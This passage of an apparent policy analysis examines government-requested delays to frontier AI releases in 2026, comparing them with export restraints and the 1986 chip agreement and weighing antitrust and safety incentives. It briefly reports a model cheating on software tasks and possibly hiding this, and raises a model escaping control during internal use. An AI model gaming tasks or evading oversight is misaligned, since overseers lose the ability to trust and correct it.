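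The limit on computing power is a closer equivalent to the export limit. A developer whose data centres are full can't take on a rival's customers, so the rival can charge more. But this limit exists with or without a government request, and a delay may loosen it, because the developer can run its older models on computers it had reserved for the new one. Researchers would need to know how much spare capacity each developer had in June to tell which effect was larger.

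The number of competitors also matters. In the two-firm models, every customer who leaves the home firm for a competitor has to go to the restrained firm. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in the United States and said that concentration did not seem to be a problem. If one of the five delays a model, customers who dislike a price rise can still switch to several other developers, including Chinese ones.

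Finally, in both models the limit is lasting and both firms know about it. OpenAI's competitors didn't know on 26 June whether the preview would last two weeks or three months, and few companies would change their prices for two weeks. A permanent review that delayed every developer would give them more reason to change prices. It would also give them time to change their plans for new data centres, and Bjorksten's result suggests that the effect on their profits could then be quite different.

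A short delay to one developer's model probably does little to weaken price competition, but a limit that all the leading developers observe together is more likely to weaken it.

### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The US-Japan agreement on computer chips shows what can happen when a government supervises prices and output for a whole group of competitors. It mainly covered DRAMs, the memory chips in computers.

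Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, describes how the market collapsed in 1985. The price of a 256K DRAM fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. Intel, Motorola and several other American companies stopped making DRAMs, and only Texas Instruments and Micron kept selling them to other companies. Three-quarters of the American chip companies' lost revenue came from a fall in demand, and Japanese firms were losing money too. But American companies that made chips for sale held only 5% of the DRAM market in 1986, according to the Cato Institute. The American industry believed Japanese chips were selling below cost and wanted protection from them.

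The United States and Japan signed a five-year semiconductor agreement on 31 July 1986. Japan promised to end below-cost sales worldwide and to help foreign companies win 20% of its own chip market (Irwin, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, 1996). To enforce the first promise, the governments set price floors. Under the *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement*, each exporter gave MITI, Japan's trade ministry, its costs and export prices for every product covered. The American government could object if a company sold chips in the United States for less than that company's own "fair value".

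A price floor based on current costs works badly for chips, because a factory's first chips are the most expensive to make. Suppose a company makes 1 million chips at $10 each while it is learning, and then 7 million at $2. Its average cost is $3, so it could charge about $3 from the start, lose money early and recover it later. A floor at current cost forces it to start at $10. It then sells fewer chips, learns more slowly and has less reason to build a large factory. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, argues that the floor therefore raised world prices and forced companies to cut capacity, much as a cartel would.

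MITI also guided output directly. Its forecasts led producers to make fewer chips, which was part of the conduct the GATT panel later ruled against. In April 1987 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronic goods because it thought Japan was breaking the agreement. Bartl's *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* concludes that the agreement and these sanctions stopped the dumping but raised chip prices and "crippled" the American electronics industry.

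Japanese companies were the main winners. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) finds that the agreement's price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, and Japanese firms held about 90% of that market. The floor didn't apply to sales within Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips for less than their American competitors. The agreement was meant to help American industry, but it raised costs for American computer makers, the chip industry's largest customers.

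During the DRAM shortage that followed, Tech Monitor reasonably defended the agreement by pointing out that market prices were well above the floors, so the floors could not be what kept them high. It argued that the alternative was anti-dumping duties of up to 188%, which would have made chips expensive only in the United States and driven computer makers abroad. Both sides could be partly right. If the floors and MITI's guidance discouraged companies from building factories in 1986 and 1987, there would be a shortage when demand recovered, with prices above the floors. But demand for computers was also rising, and Baldwin's argument depends on how much capacity companies would have built without the agreement.

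High prices also helped producers outside Japan. South Korea's Samsung had started making DRAMs before the agreement and was the world's largest producer by the early 1990s. It would probably have expanded anyway, since it was investing heavily throughout the decade, but high prices made the expansion easier to finance. The Japanese producers could keep up their joint profits only until a large new supplier arrived. By then, American chip buyers had campaigned against the price floors, and the governments had removed them when renegotiating the agreement in 1991.

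### Antitrust law and requested restraints

If companies had fixed the same prices or export volumes among themselves, they would have risked prosecution under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Whether a government's request protects them has been uncertain since the steel restraints that began in 1969.

In 1972 Consumers Union sued the Secretary of State and foreign and American steel producers over those restraints. It dropped its antitrust claim before trial, so the courts never decided whether the producers had broken antitrust law. The trial judge nevertheless wrote that the president had no power to exempt them from that law. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), an appeals court set that remark aside but held that the State Department could lawfully negotiate the restraints. Congress then passed section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974, which gave antitrust immunity to companies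 that had limited steel exports at the State Department's request, provided the arrangement ended by 1 January 1975. The section did not protect other industries or cover later restraints.

Japanese carmakers therefore had reason to worry in 1981. Japan's government had accepted the limit voluntarily, but it addressed their concern by making the limit compulsory for them. American courts may excuse a company for conduct that a foreign government has ordered within its own territory. In May 1981 Attorney General William French Smith wrote to Japan's ambassador that the Justice Department would regard the carmakers' compliance with the limit, and with MITI's division of it among them, as compelled. He believed the courts would do the same. MITI gave each carmaker written instructions and was ready to require export licences if they failed to comply.

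In 1982 a weaker form of guidance led to an antitrust investigation. The US Commerce Department warned MITI that it might monitor Japanese chip prices, MITI passed the warning on, and Japanese companies shipped fewer chips to the United States. A few months later the Justice Department began to investigate whether they had colluded to raise American prices. Nothing came of the investigation, but Irwin cites it as a case of two agencies working against each other. The Justice Department had also objected to collecting Japanese chip prices, as opposed to quantities, because that might violate laws against price fixing. The 1986 semiconductor agreement required companies to report both their prices and their costs.

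An American AI developer can't use the foreign-compulsion defence available to Toyota, because the government making the request is its own. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity for a joint buying programme merely because federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The White House has also said that release decisions rest entirely with the companies, which makes it even harder for a developer to claim it was compelled.

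OpenAI probably didn't need such a defence in June. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade, and OpenAI made its decision after a government request, without any known agreement with a competitor. The legal risk rises when several developers decide together how fast to go.

### The proposed slowdown and the antitrust agencies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind expressed support that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption.

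Four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September in *Buist v. Anthropic*, seeking triple damages and an injunction. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would give customers less for the same subscription price. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their case rests almost entirely on public statements, including one by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

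The plaintiffs don't dispute that the safety concerns are real. Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also don't object to a company slowing down by itself. A 1978 Supreme Court decision helps their case. The Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that safety could not justify an agreement to avoid competition. It will be harder for the plaintiffs to prove that the companies agreed on anything specific. Executives who publicly endorse the same goal haven't necessarily promised each other to delay a model, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November could have been its own decision.

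In April, before Amodei's essay appeared, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI but also wanted companies to obey the law on information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that they wanted barriers to entry to protect their position. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

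By October the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

Some lawyers think developers can cooperate a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from trying them. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to remove that fear. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees several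 existing routes to coordination, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

None of this makes a joint slowdown safe from prosecution. Two companies that test each other's models can still compete on price, quality and release dates, whereas a slowdown restricts competition directly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated rollout is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Companies have little official guidance on this question. The antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to issue new ones, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center.

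### The September accord

The six-company accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is much less like a cartel than the chip agreement was. Its commitments may raise costs, but they don't limit what a company sells or when. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary path to self-regulation.

Common deadlines could still lead to coordination if the companies used their meetings to compare release schedules. A shared auditor could create the same risk by passing one client's plans to another. MITI had data on every chipmaker's costs and prices, so it was well placed to guide them all towards lower output. Competitors would learn much less from an auditor who reports only whether a company meets its safety standards.

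The White House's involvement doesn't guarantee legal protection. On 30 September, the day after the companies signed, news emerged of an FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it concerns harm to consumers, so it isn't known to involve the accord. Stan reports that Ferguson, who runs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the accord's December deadlines with the companies. His two roles may make it less likely that one part of the government will challenge what another has requested, as happened with chips in 1982, but they don't stop customers from suing.

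### OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

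Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity.

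Developers could respond to a limit on perplexity by improving everything else, much as carmakers responded to export restraints by upgrading quality. The more they did so, the less the limit would reduce competition or improve safety.

A limit that did work would affect competition more than the delay of GPT-5.6. Each developer would know that its main rivals couldn't release a much better model for a while, so it could spend less on trying to overtake them and would feel less pressure to cut prices. Any successful joint limit would have this effect, whatever its purpose, so the effect doesn't show that OpenAI proposed the limit to raise profits. The companies could still compete on price, speed and reliability below the limit, whereas Japanese chipmakers under a price floor could not fully compete on price.

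Outside suppliers would also reduce the gain. If American developers stopped at a capability limit for six months while Moonshot, about three months behind, kept improving at its usual pace, Moonshot would catch up halfway through. For the remaining three months, American companies would have no capability lead to charge for. Extending the limit to Chinese developers would prevent this, but it would also remove the competition that kept prices down.

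The proposal's legal position depends on who adopts the limit. Each company would be obeying the law if Congress or an agency with the necessary authority imposed it, but if the companies adopted it by agreement, they would be doing much of what the plaintiffs in *Buist* already accuse them of. Publishing figures, as Anthropic has decided to do, is less risky than exchanging them in private because customers and smaller developers can see them too, but public announcements can also help competitors coordinate.

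### Amazon's warning before the Fable directive

A company can also use the government to restrain a competitor without any agreement. Amazon's warning to officials about Fable 5, a day before the export control directive, raises that possibility.

Amazon develops its own AI models, so it competes with Anthropic. But it also invests in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so it stood to lose money when those models went offline. That makes a simple plot to harm a rival unlikely. Amazon could also have feared for its own systems and customers, and others were pressing officials to act too.

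The episode still shows how quickly a private complaint can lead to a restraint. The 1980 petitions for protection from Japanese cars were public, their opponents could answer, and the International Trade Commission took months to decide. In June 2026 the government acted within a day or so, before Anthropic's customers or its other competitors could respond. Officials need to act fast if a danger is real, but they then have to rely heavily on the companies that bring them the information.

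Antitrust law does little to discourage such complaints. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt trucking companies, even if that was their purpose. Companies have a broad right to petition the government, although it doesn't cover sham complaints. A company that gave the government a true but exaggerated warning about a rival's product would therefore face little legal risk.

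The restrained companies may be more cautious. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that developers were afraid to press the White House for clear rules in case it retaliated with export controls. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry was preparing a "coordinated push" for a formal framework. He warned that companies would keep getting unpredictable treatment if they couldn't agree on a standard approach to safety. Threats against individual developers can lead them to work together, even though the government hasn't asked them to restrict competition.

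### What a concentration index misses

Economists often measure competition in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index is useful for judging mergers but can easily mislead about how a release delay affects competition.

In this invented example, four AI developers start with the market shares in the first row. A delay then shifts five percentage points from the leader to the second company.

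| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 3,150 |
| After A's model is delayed | 35% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 3,150 |
| If D loses half its share to A and B instead | 42.5% | 37.5% | 15% | 5% | 3,463 |

Because of the delay, A has lost an eighth of its sales and B has become the leader, but the concentration index hasn't changed. It would rise by 313 points if a review process drove half of D's customers to the two largest companies. A merger that raised the index that much would have drawn close attention under the US agencies' 2023 guidelines, which treated an increase of more than 100 points as a warning sign in a market where the index was above 1,800.

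The index can also barely change when prices rise. In Krishna's example, the two firms start with equal sales and an HHI of 5,000. After the restraint, the HHI based on their average sales is about 5,008, although the home firm's average price has risen by 11% and the foreign firm's by 13%.

Market shares in AI also depend on whether they are measured by tokens or revenue. Because the leading model can change within weeks, a three-month average could hide both a delay and the recovery from it.

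Prices for the same task would be more informative, as would the time between one developer's best release and a rival's better one. In March Baasch cited developers repeatedly overtaking each other on benchmarks as a sign of healthy competition. If they overtook each other less often after agreeing on a common limit, and prices for a given capability also fell more slowly, that would be better evidence of weaker competition than a change in the HHI. Researchers would still have to rule out a chip shortage or a general slowdown in technical progress as causes.

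## Whether a delay makes developers more careful

One possible benefit of weaker competition is that developers take more care over safety. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to release a model before making it safe. If the government makes the developer wait anyway, it can do safety work during the wait without losing any time in the lead. Developers may still not do the work, and a delay can even give them reasons to do less.

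### The race to release a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the pressure to skip safety work. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a matter of luck, but the team chooses its safety level, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with 70% probability and causes a disaster with 30% probability.

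The table shows the chance of a disaster according to the model's formulas, assuming each team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability varies between 0 and 2, so luck can matter twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
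| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it adds a one-point risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team cuts. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time without cutting, so it has less to lose, and all five cut their safety level to 0.4.

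Knowing more increases the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. However, extra teams reduce the danger if capability matters far more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that gambled.

The result about information also depends on teams choosing their safety level only once. Companies that release several models a year can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a technology until they decide to stop, where each advance risks a disaster that would ruin both. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop in time. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm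 that stops can't count on its rival to follow soon. They always race if neither is confident enough that the other will behave rationally. Frontier developers are probably closer to this model, in which secrecy is more dangerous than openness.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split a limited budget between speed and safety. Having more firms shifts their combined budget towards speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching their goal would on average leave them worse off.

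Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a scenario in which three labs race to take AI from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months at racing speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If only one lab slowed down that much, the risk would still be 57%. When Gan assumes a starting risk of 25% instead, a common limit reduces it to 3.8%.

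Safer technology can also encourage labs to go faster. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. They speed up instead, so the risk falls only to 66%.

Delaying one developer's release could make that developer less careful with its next model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's risks could lead the other to take more. A game is weak evidence about a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it suggests that the government should look at what a delayed developer does afterwards.

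### Safety work during a compulsory hold

Suppose a developer has a finished model and is considering 20 more days of safety work. If a lead is worth $10 million a day, the invented figure used earlier, waiting would cost the developer $200 million. The work would save it $120 million in expected harm, such as lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs. The developer would end up $80 million worse off, so it skips the work.

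If the government makes the developer wait 30 days regardless of what it does, the developer can finish the work during that time without further delaying the release. Doing the work then gains it $120 million.

A developer that pauses for 20 days should expect a rival to release something in the meantime. In the sample in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Anthropic released 8 of 30 frontier versions, and the median one came a week after a rival's frontier release.

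The hold has to be long enough for the work. Suppose the work takes 45 days and is worth $120 million to the company, and each day of delay beyond the hold costs $10 million. The company will then wait at most 12 days after the hold ends. A 30-day hold leaves 15 days of work, which would cost $150 million, so the company skips it.

The hold costs the company $300 million, and the work gains it only $120 million. The case for making it wait therefore depends on harm to other people, which the company doesn't count. If the same work would spare the public an expected $500 million in damage from cyberattacks, it is worth $620 million in total. A 20-day hold would have produced the same work for $200 million. If all the leading developers had to wait, each could do the work without falling behind the others.

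Developers sometimes delay a release without a hold, as Anthropic did in November. At $10 million a day, its six-week delay would cost $420 million. Anthropic must have expected to avoid at least that much harm or to lose less per day, or it had other reasons to wait.

### How the benefit can disappear

A developer can fill the hold with ordinary work by submitting an unfinished model. Suppose the model in the example still needs 25 days of ordinary work, such as fixing bugs, and the same engineers would do the safety work. If the developer submits the model now, the engineers can finish the ordinary work during the hold, but they have only five days left for safety. Twenty days of safety work would delay the release by 15 days and cost $150 million, so the developer skips it again. Officials would also spend part of the hold testing a version that nobody will use.

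The June order lets a developer approach the government while a model is still in development, which gives officials early warning. The government could start the delay only when it receives the final version. But if every later repair restarted the delay, developers would avoid making them.

A review that ends sooner for well-prepared models would encourage developers to do safety work before submitting them. In the example, the company loses a net $80 million on this work, so the work would have to shorten the review by more than eight days to be worth doing.

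Developers may also rely on the government's tests instead of their own. Suppose a model's flaws would cost the company an expected $150 million, and its own safety work would prevent 80% of that, the $120 million in the example. If the work costs $60 million in staff time and computing, it is still worth doing during a hold.

Now suppose the government's tests would prevent 60% of the harm, leaving $60 million. The company's own work would prevent 80% of that, or $48 million, which is less than the $60 million the work costs. The company therefore leaves the testing to officials, and the expected harm stays at $60 million. If the government had imposed the hold without testing anything, the expected harm would have been only $30 million.

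Finally, a developer can avoid the hold by keeping its model just below the threshold for review. The hold costs the company $300 million, including staff and computing, and gives it time for extra safety work that earns it $60 million. The company would therefore give up as much as $240 million in profit to avoid the hold. It could then release a model almost as capable as one that needs a review, without doing the extra safety work.

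A secret threshold is harder for developers to aim for. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration chose which medical devices to deregulate after 1995. The agency scored each type of device by its yearly number of adverse events and picked those below a cutoff that nobody had known in advance, so manufacturers could not aim for it. The classified test in the June order offers the same protection at first, but a company that submits several models could gradually learn where the threshold lies.

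### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

Officials can also be less careful when they are short of time. Since 1992 the FDA has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the finding. Drugs with unclear risks may also take longer to review, which would bring them closer to the deadline even if officials never rushed.

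A similar pattern appears around informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.64% of all drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved just before these deadlines had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year.

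The 30-day limit in the June order could create the same pressure. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that nobody knows what happens if officials haven't finished by then, or still disagree with the developer about repairs. Because the review is voluntary, the developer could release the model anyway, but it would risk legal and financial retaliation. But officials who can informally ask for more time have less reason to rush than the FDA does. This hurts the developer, because it can't predict when the review will end.

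*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of each kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, or 7.2 extra months. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. An earlier version of the study used approvals from 1977 to 2007.

Smith School of Business' *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* attributes pioneers' extra wait more to regulatory uncertainty than to the newness of the technology, which had little effect. The wait used up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Companies short of money were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among the firms that followed them.

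Stern measured time and money rather than injuries, so the study doesn't show whether the longer reviews made devices safer. But if the extra months came from officials working out what to ask for, manufacturers did not necessarily spend them improving their products. An AI developer in the same position might let a rival go through the first review of a new capability, then submit its own model once the requirements are clearer. That would delay the first release without making either company more careful.

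The best evidence that companies rely on official approval comes from Rogers. FDA approval protected the makers of many devices from lawsuits by injured patients. When the agency moved moderate-risk devices into its lowest class, which needs no approval, manufacturers lost that protection. Adverse events then fell relative to similar devices, and safety featured more prominently in new patents.

Two further results suggest that the threat of lawsuits was the reason. Safety improved most among large companies, which can't escape damages by going bankrupt. Safety did not change noticeably after a later round of deregulation, when manufacturers had no legal protection to lose.

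But these were established products with known risks. When the FDA moved devices from its strictest class to the middle one, some adverse events became more common, although the increase was not statistically significant. A new AI model is more like a device in the strictest class. A developer would also struggle to use a government review as a defence in court, since the White House says it doesn't approve releases. The developer could still cut its own testing to save money, as in the example.

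### Changes to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive". This is the most direct evidence that a requested delay can improve a model. But Altman did not list the changes, so they could have been anything from major new safeguards to small adjustments. He also had a reason to praise the officials, because they would be reviewing OpenAI's later models.

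OpenAI might have made some of the changes without the request, since developers usually keep fixing a model until it launches. Outside testing had also begun well before the 13-day preview, as Axios quotes an X post by one company's chief executive about testing the model for months.

The review may also have left other problems unaddressed. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI seemed to be detecting this behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. The government had asked for the delay because of the model's hacking ability. A developer under review has most reason to work on whatever worries officials, even if another problem is more serious.

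Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 are easier to identify. While the model was offline, the company trained its filter against the reported jailbreak. The export control directive very probably caused this work, since Anthropic had argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had refused to withdraw the model over it.

Anthropic had a stronger incentive than a fixed hold provides, because it had to satisfy officials before it could sell the model again. In the worked example, the developer does the safety work because it loses nothing by using the time. The filter is therefore good evidence that a government can get a specific fix by keeping a product off the market, but weaker evidence that developers will use any spare time for safety. It is also unclear how much safer the filter made the public, since less capable models could find the same software flaws.

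A delay can reduce harm even if the developer changes nothing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between people who repair software and people who attack it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Defenders do best in this contest when they get a better AI model before attackers do. Releasing the model to everyone at once speeds up both sides and leaves the attackers with their advantage, while withholding it from everyone helps neither side.

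Mozilla used early access to Mythos in this way, finding and fixing 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. The size of the benefit in Landolt and colleagues' model is uncertain because they used a panel of language models to estimate what each side could do. Still, the value of the GPT-5.6 preview depended partly on whether the roughly 20 approved organisations used the model to repair important software. If attacks were rarer afterwards, that could be because defenders had a head start rather than because OpenAI had been more careful.

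### Reporting weaknesses

A developer that finds a weakness in its own model has to decide whether to tell the government. If officials decide each case separately, the developer can't know whether they will thank it or order the model off the market.

Suppose an order would cost the developer $400 million, and reporting a weakness carries a 25% chance of an order. The expected cost of reporting is $100 million. If the developer says nothing, there is a 15% chance that someone else reports the weakness, and a 60% chance of an order if they do. The overall chance of an order is then 9%, and the expected cost is $36 million. The developer therefore keeps quiet, even though officials would treat it more harshly if they found out from someone else. If officials could credibly reduce the chance of an order after a voluntary report to 5%, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $20 million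 and the developer would report the weakness.

The developer could also stop looking for flaws so that it has nothing to report. This is worse than finding flaws and not reporting them, because a company that knows about a flaw can at least fix it.

Events in 2026 partly support this worry. Anthropic told officials which organisations it had added to the Mythos programme, and the government trusted the company less as a result. In June, the administration acted on another company's warning before the testing process in its own order existed. The Brennan Center argues that this made it harder to predict how officials would use what they learn.

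However, Amazon had reported the jailbreak, so the government did not punish Anthropic for reporting it. Developers could just as easily learn from the case to search harder, so that they find a flaw before a competitor does. Which lesson they take from June depends on how officials treat the next company that reports a flaw in its own model, and there is no public example yet.

### Use inside the company

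A release delay stops customers from using a model, but the developer's engineers can still use it to write code, run experiments and begin work on its successor. The computing power that would have served customers may also become available for research.

This matters most for models that speed up AI research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many participants expected companies to keep such models to themselves. Selling them would help competitors and use computing power that could go to research, and rivals might copy them by training on the models' answers. A developer that never planned to sell a model loses nothing if the government delays its release.

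A delay could even make the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can see each other's progress only after a lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build up a lead before its rival notices. The lead equals

lag × (1 − safe speed)

where the safe speed is the pace at which safety research can keep up, as a share of the firms' top speed. If safety research can keep up with half the top speed and the lag is 60 days, the firm gains a lead worth 30 days of development at full speed. If a secret 30-day review lengthens the lag to 90 days, the lead grows to 45 days, so breaking the understanding becomes more tempting.

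The public preview of GPT-5.6 did not have this effect, because OpenAI announced the model when the preview began. A confidential review under the August framework could have this effect if competitors learned about a model only after the review ended. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator such as METR could track progress inside companies, which would shorten the lag before competitors learn of it.

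The leaked terms of the framework would limit employees' access to a model during its review, which partly addresses the objection. But it isn't clear how strict that limit is, and the review is voluntary. Also, if a rule covered only the model under review, the developer could still train the next one.

The strength of this objection depends on the type of danger. A delay can protect the public from criminals who would use a new model to attack hospitals or banks, because they can't get the model before its release. It protects much less against a model that escapes its developer's control during internal use. Gan's common rule reduces the risk of losing control by limiting research itself, which none of the 2026 requests did.

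### Records that would settle the question

Developers and the government already have, or could easily keep, most of the records needed to find out whether delays make companies more careful.

| Record | If delays make developers more careful | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests on the submitted and released versions | The released version is safer than the developer's earlier plans would explain | The versions are equally safe, or the developer had already planned the changes |
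| The developer's own testing before submission | It stays the same or increases | It falls as developers rely on officials |
| Weaknesses that developers report themselves | Reports continue after officials have acted on one | Reports stop, while outsiders keep finding flaws |
| Use of the delayed model inside the company | Mainly testing and repairs | Mainly research on the next model |

The most useful first step would be to compare the submitted and released versions of a model, but this needs a control group. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers get past a model's safeguards in 12% of attempts when the developer submits it and 4% when it is released 30 days later. If the rate for earlier models fell from 12% to 7% in the 30 days before an ordinary launch, the delay would account for only three percentage points of the eight-point drop.

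Researchers would have to run the same attacks on every version, including attacks the developer had not seen, because a company can easily train a model to resist known ones. They would also need to count how often each version refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the attack tests. CAISI could make the comparison if it kept a copy of each model as the developer first submitted it.

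## Choosing between a request, a published rule and a licence

Officials may want time to test a model even if the developer does no extra safety work in the meantime. They can get it in five main ways:

- An **informal request** asks one developer to wait.
- A **published voluntary standard** lists the tests and controls a developer should have, and companies choose whether to adopt it.
- An **equal waiting period** holds back every covered model for the same number of days.
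- Under a **statutory licence**, a developer can't release a covered model until an agency approves it.
- A **court-ordered block** stops one model after the government persuades a judge that it is dangerous.

| | Who gains | Whom it keeps out | Predictability | Speed | Reward for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Rivals that get no request; customers with early access | All other customers | Low | Hours or days | Weak, unless officials state what would end the delay |
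| Published voluntary standard | Companies that already meet it; auditors | Nobody by law, but customers may avoid companies that don't sign | High for the content, low for the consequences of refusing | Months to write; can't stop a particular model | Good if auditors are strict |
| Equal waiting period | Foreign developers and those below the threshold | All customers, for a fixed time | High | Automatic once a law is in force | Provides time for the work but doesn't require it |
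| Statutory licence | Established developers | Developers that can't afford the process | High if the criteria and deadlines are clear | A year or more to set up, then weeks or months per model | Strong, because approval depends on it |
| Court-ordered block | Rivals of the blocked developer | Customers of one model | High | Depends on how quickly officials can gather evidence | Weak for any danger too small for a court to act on |

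Nobody has tried all five on frontier AI, so these ratings are rough. But governments once faced a similar choice in trade, between a formal procedure and a quiet request, and mostly chose the request.

### Why importing governments preferred VERs

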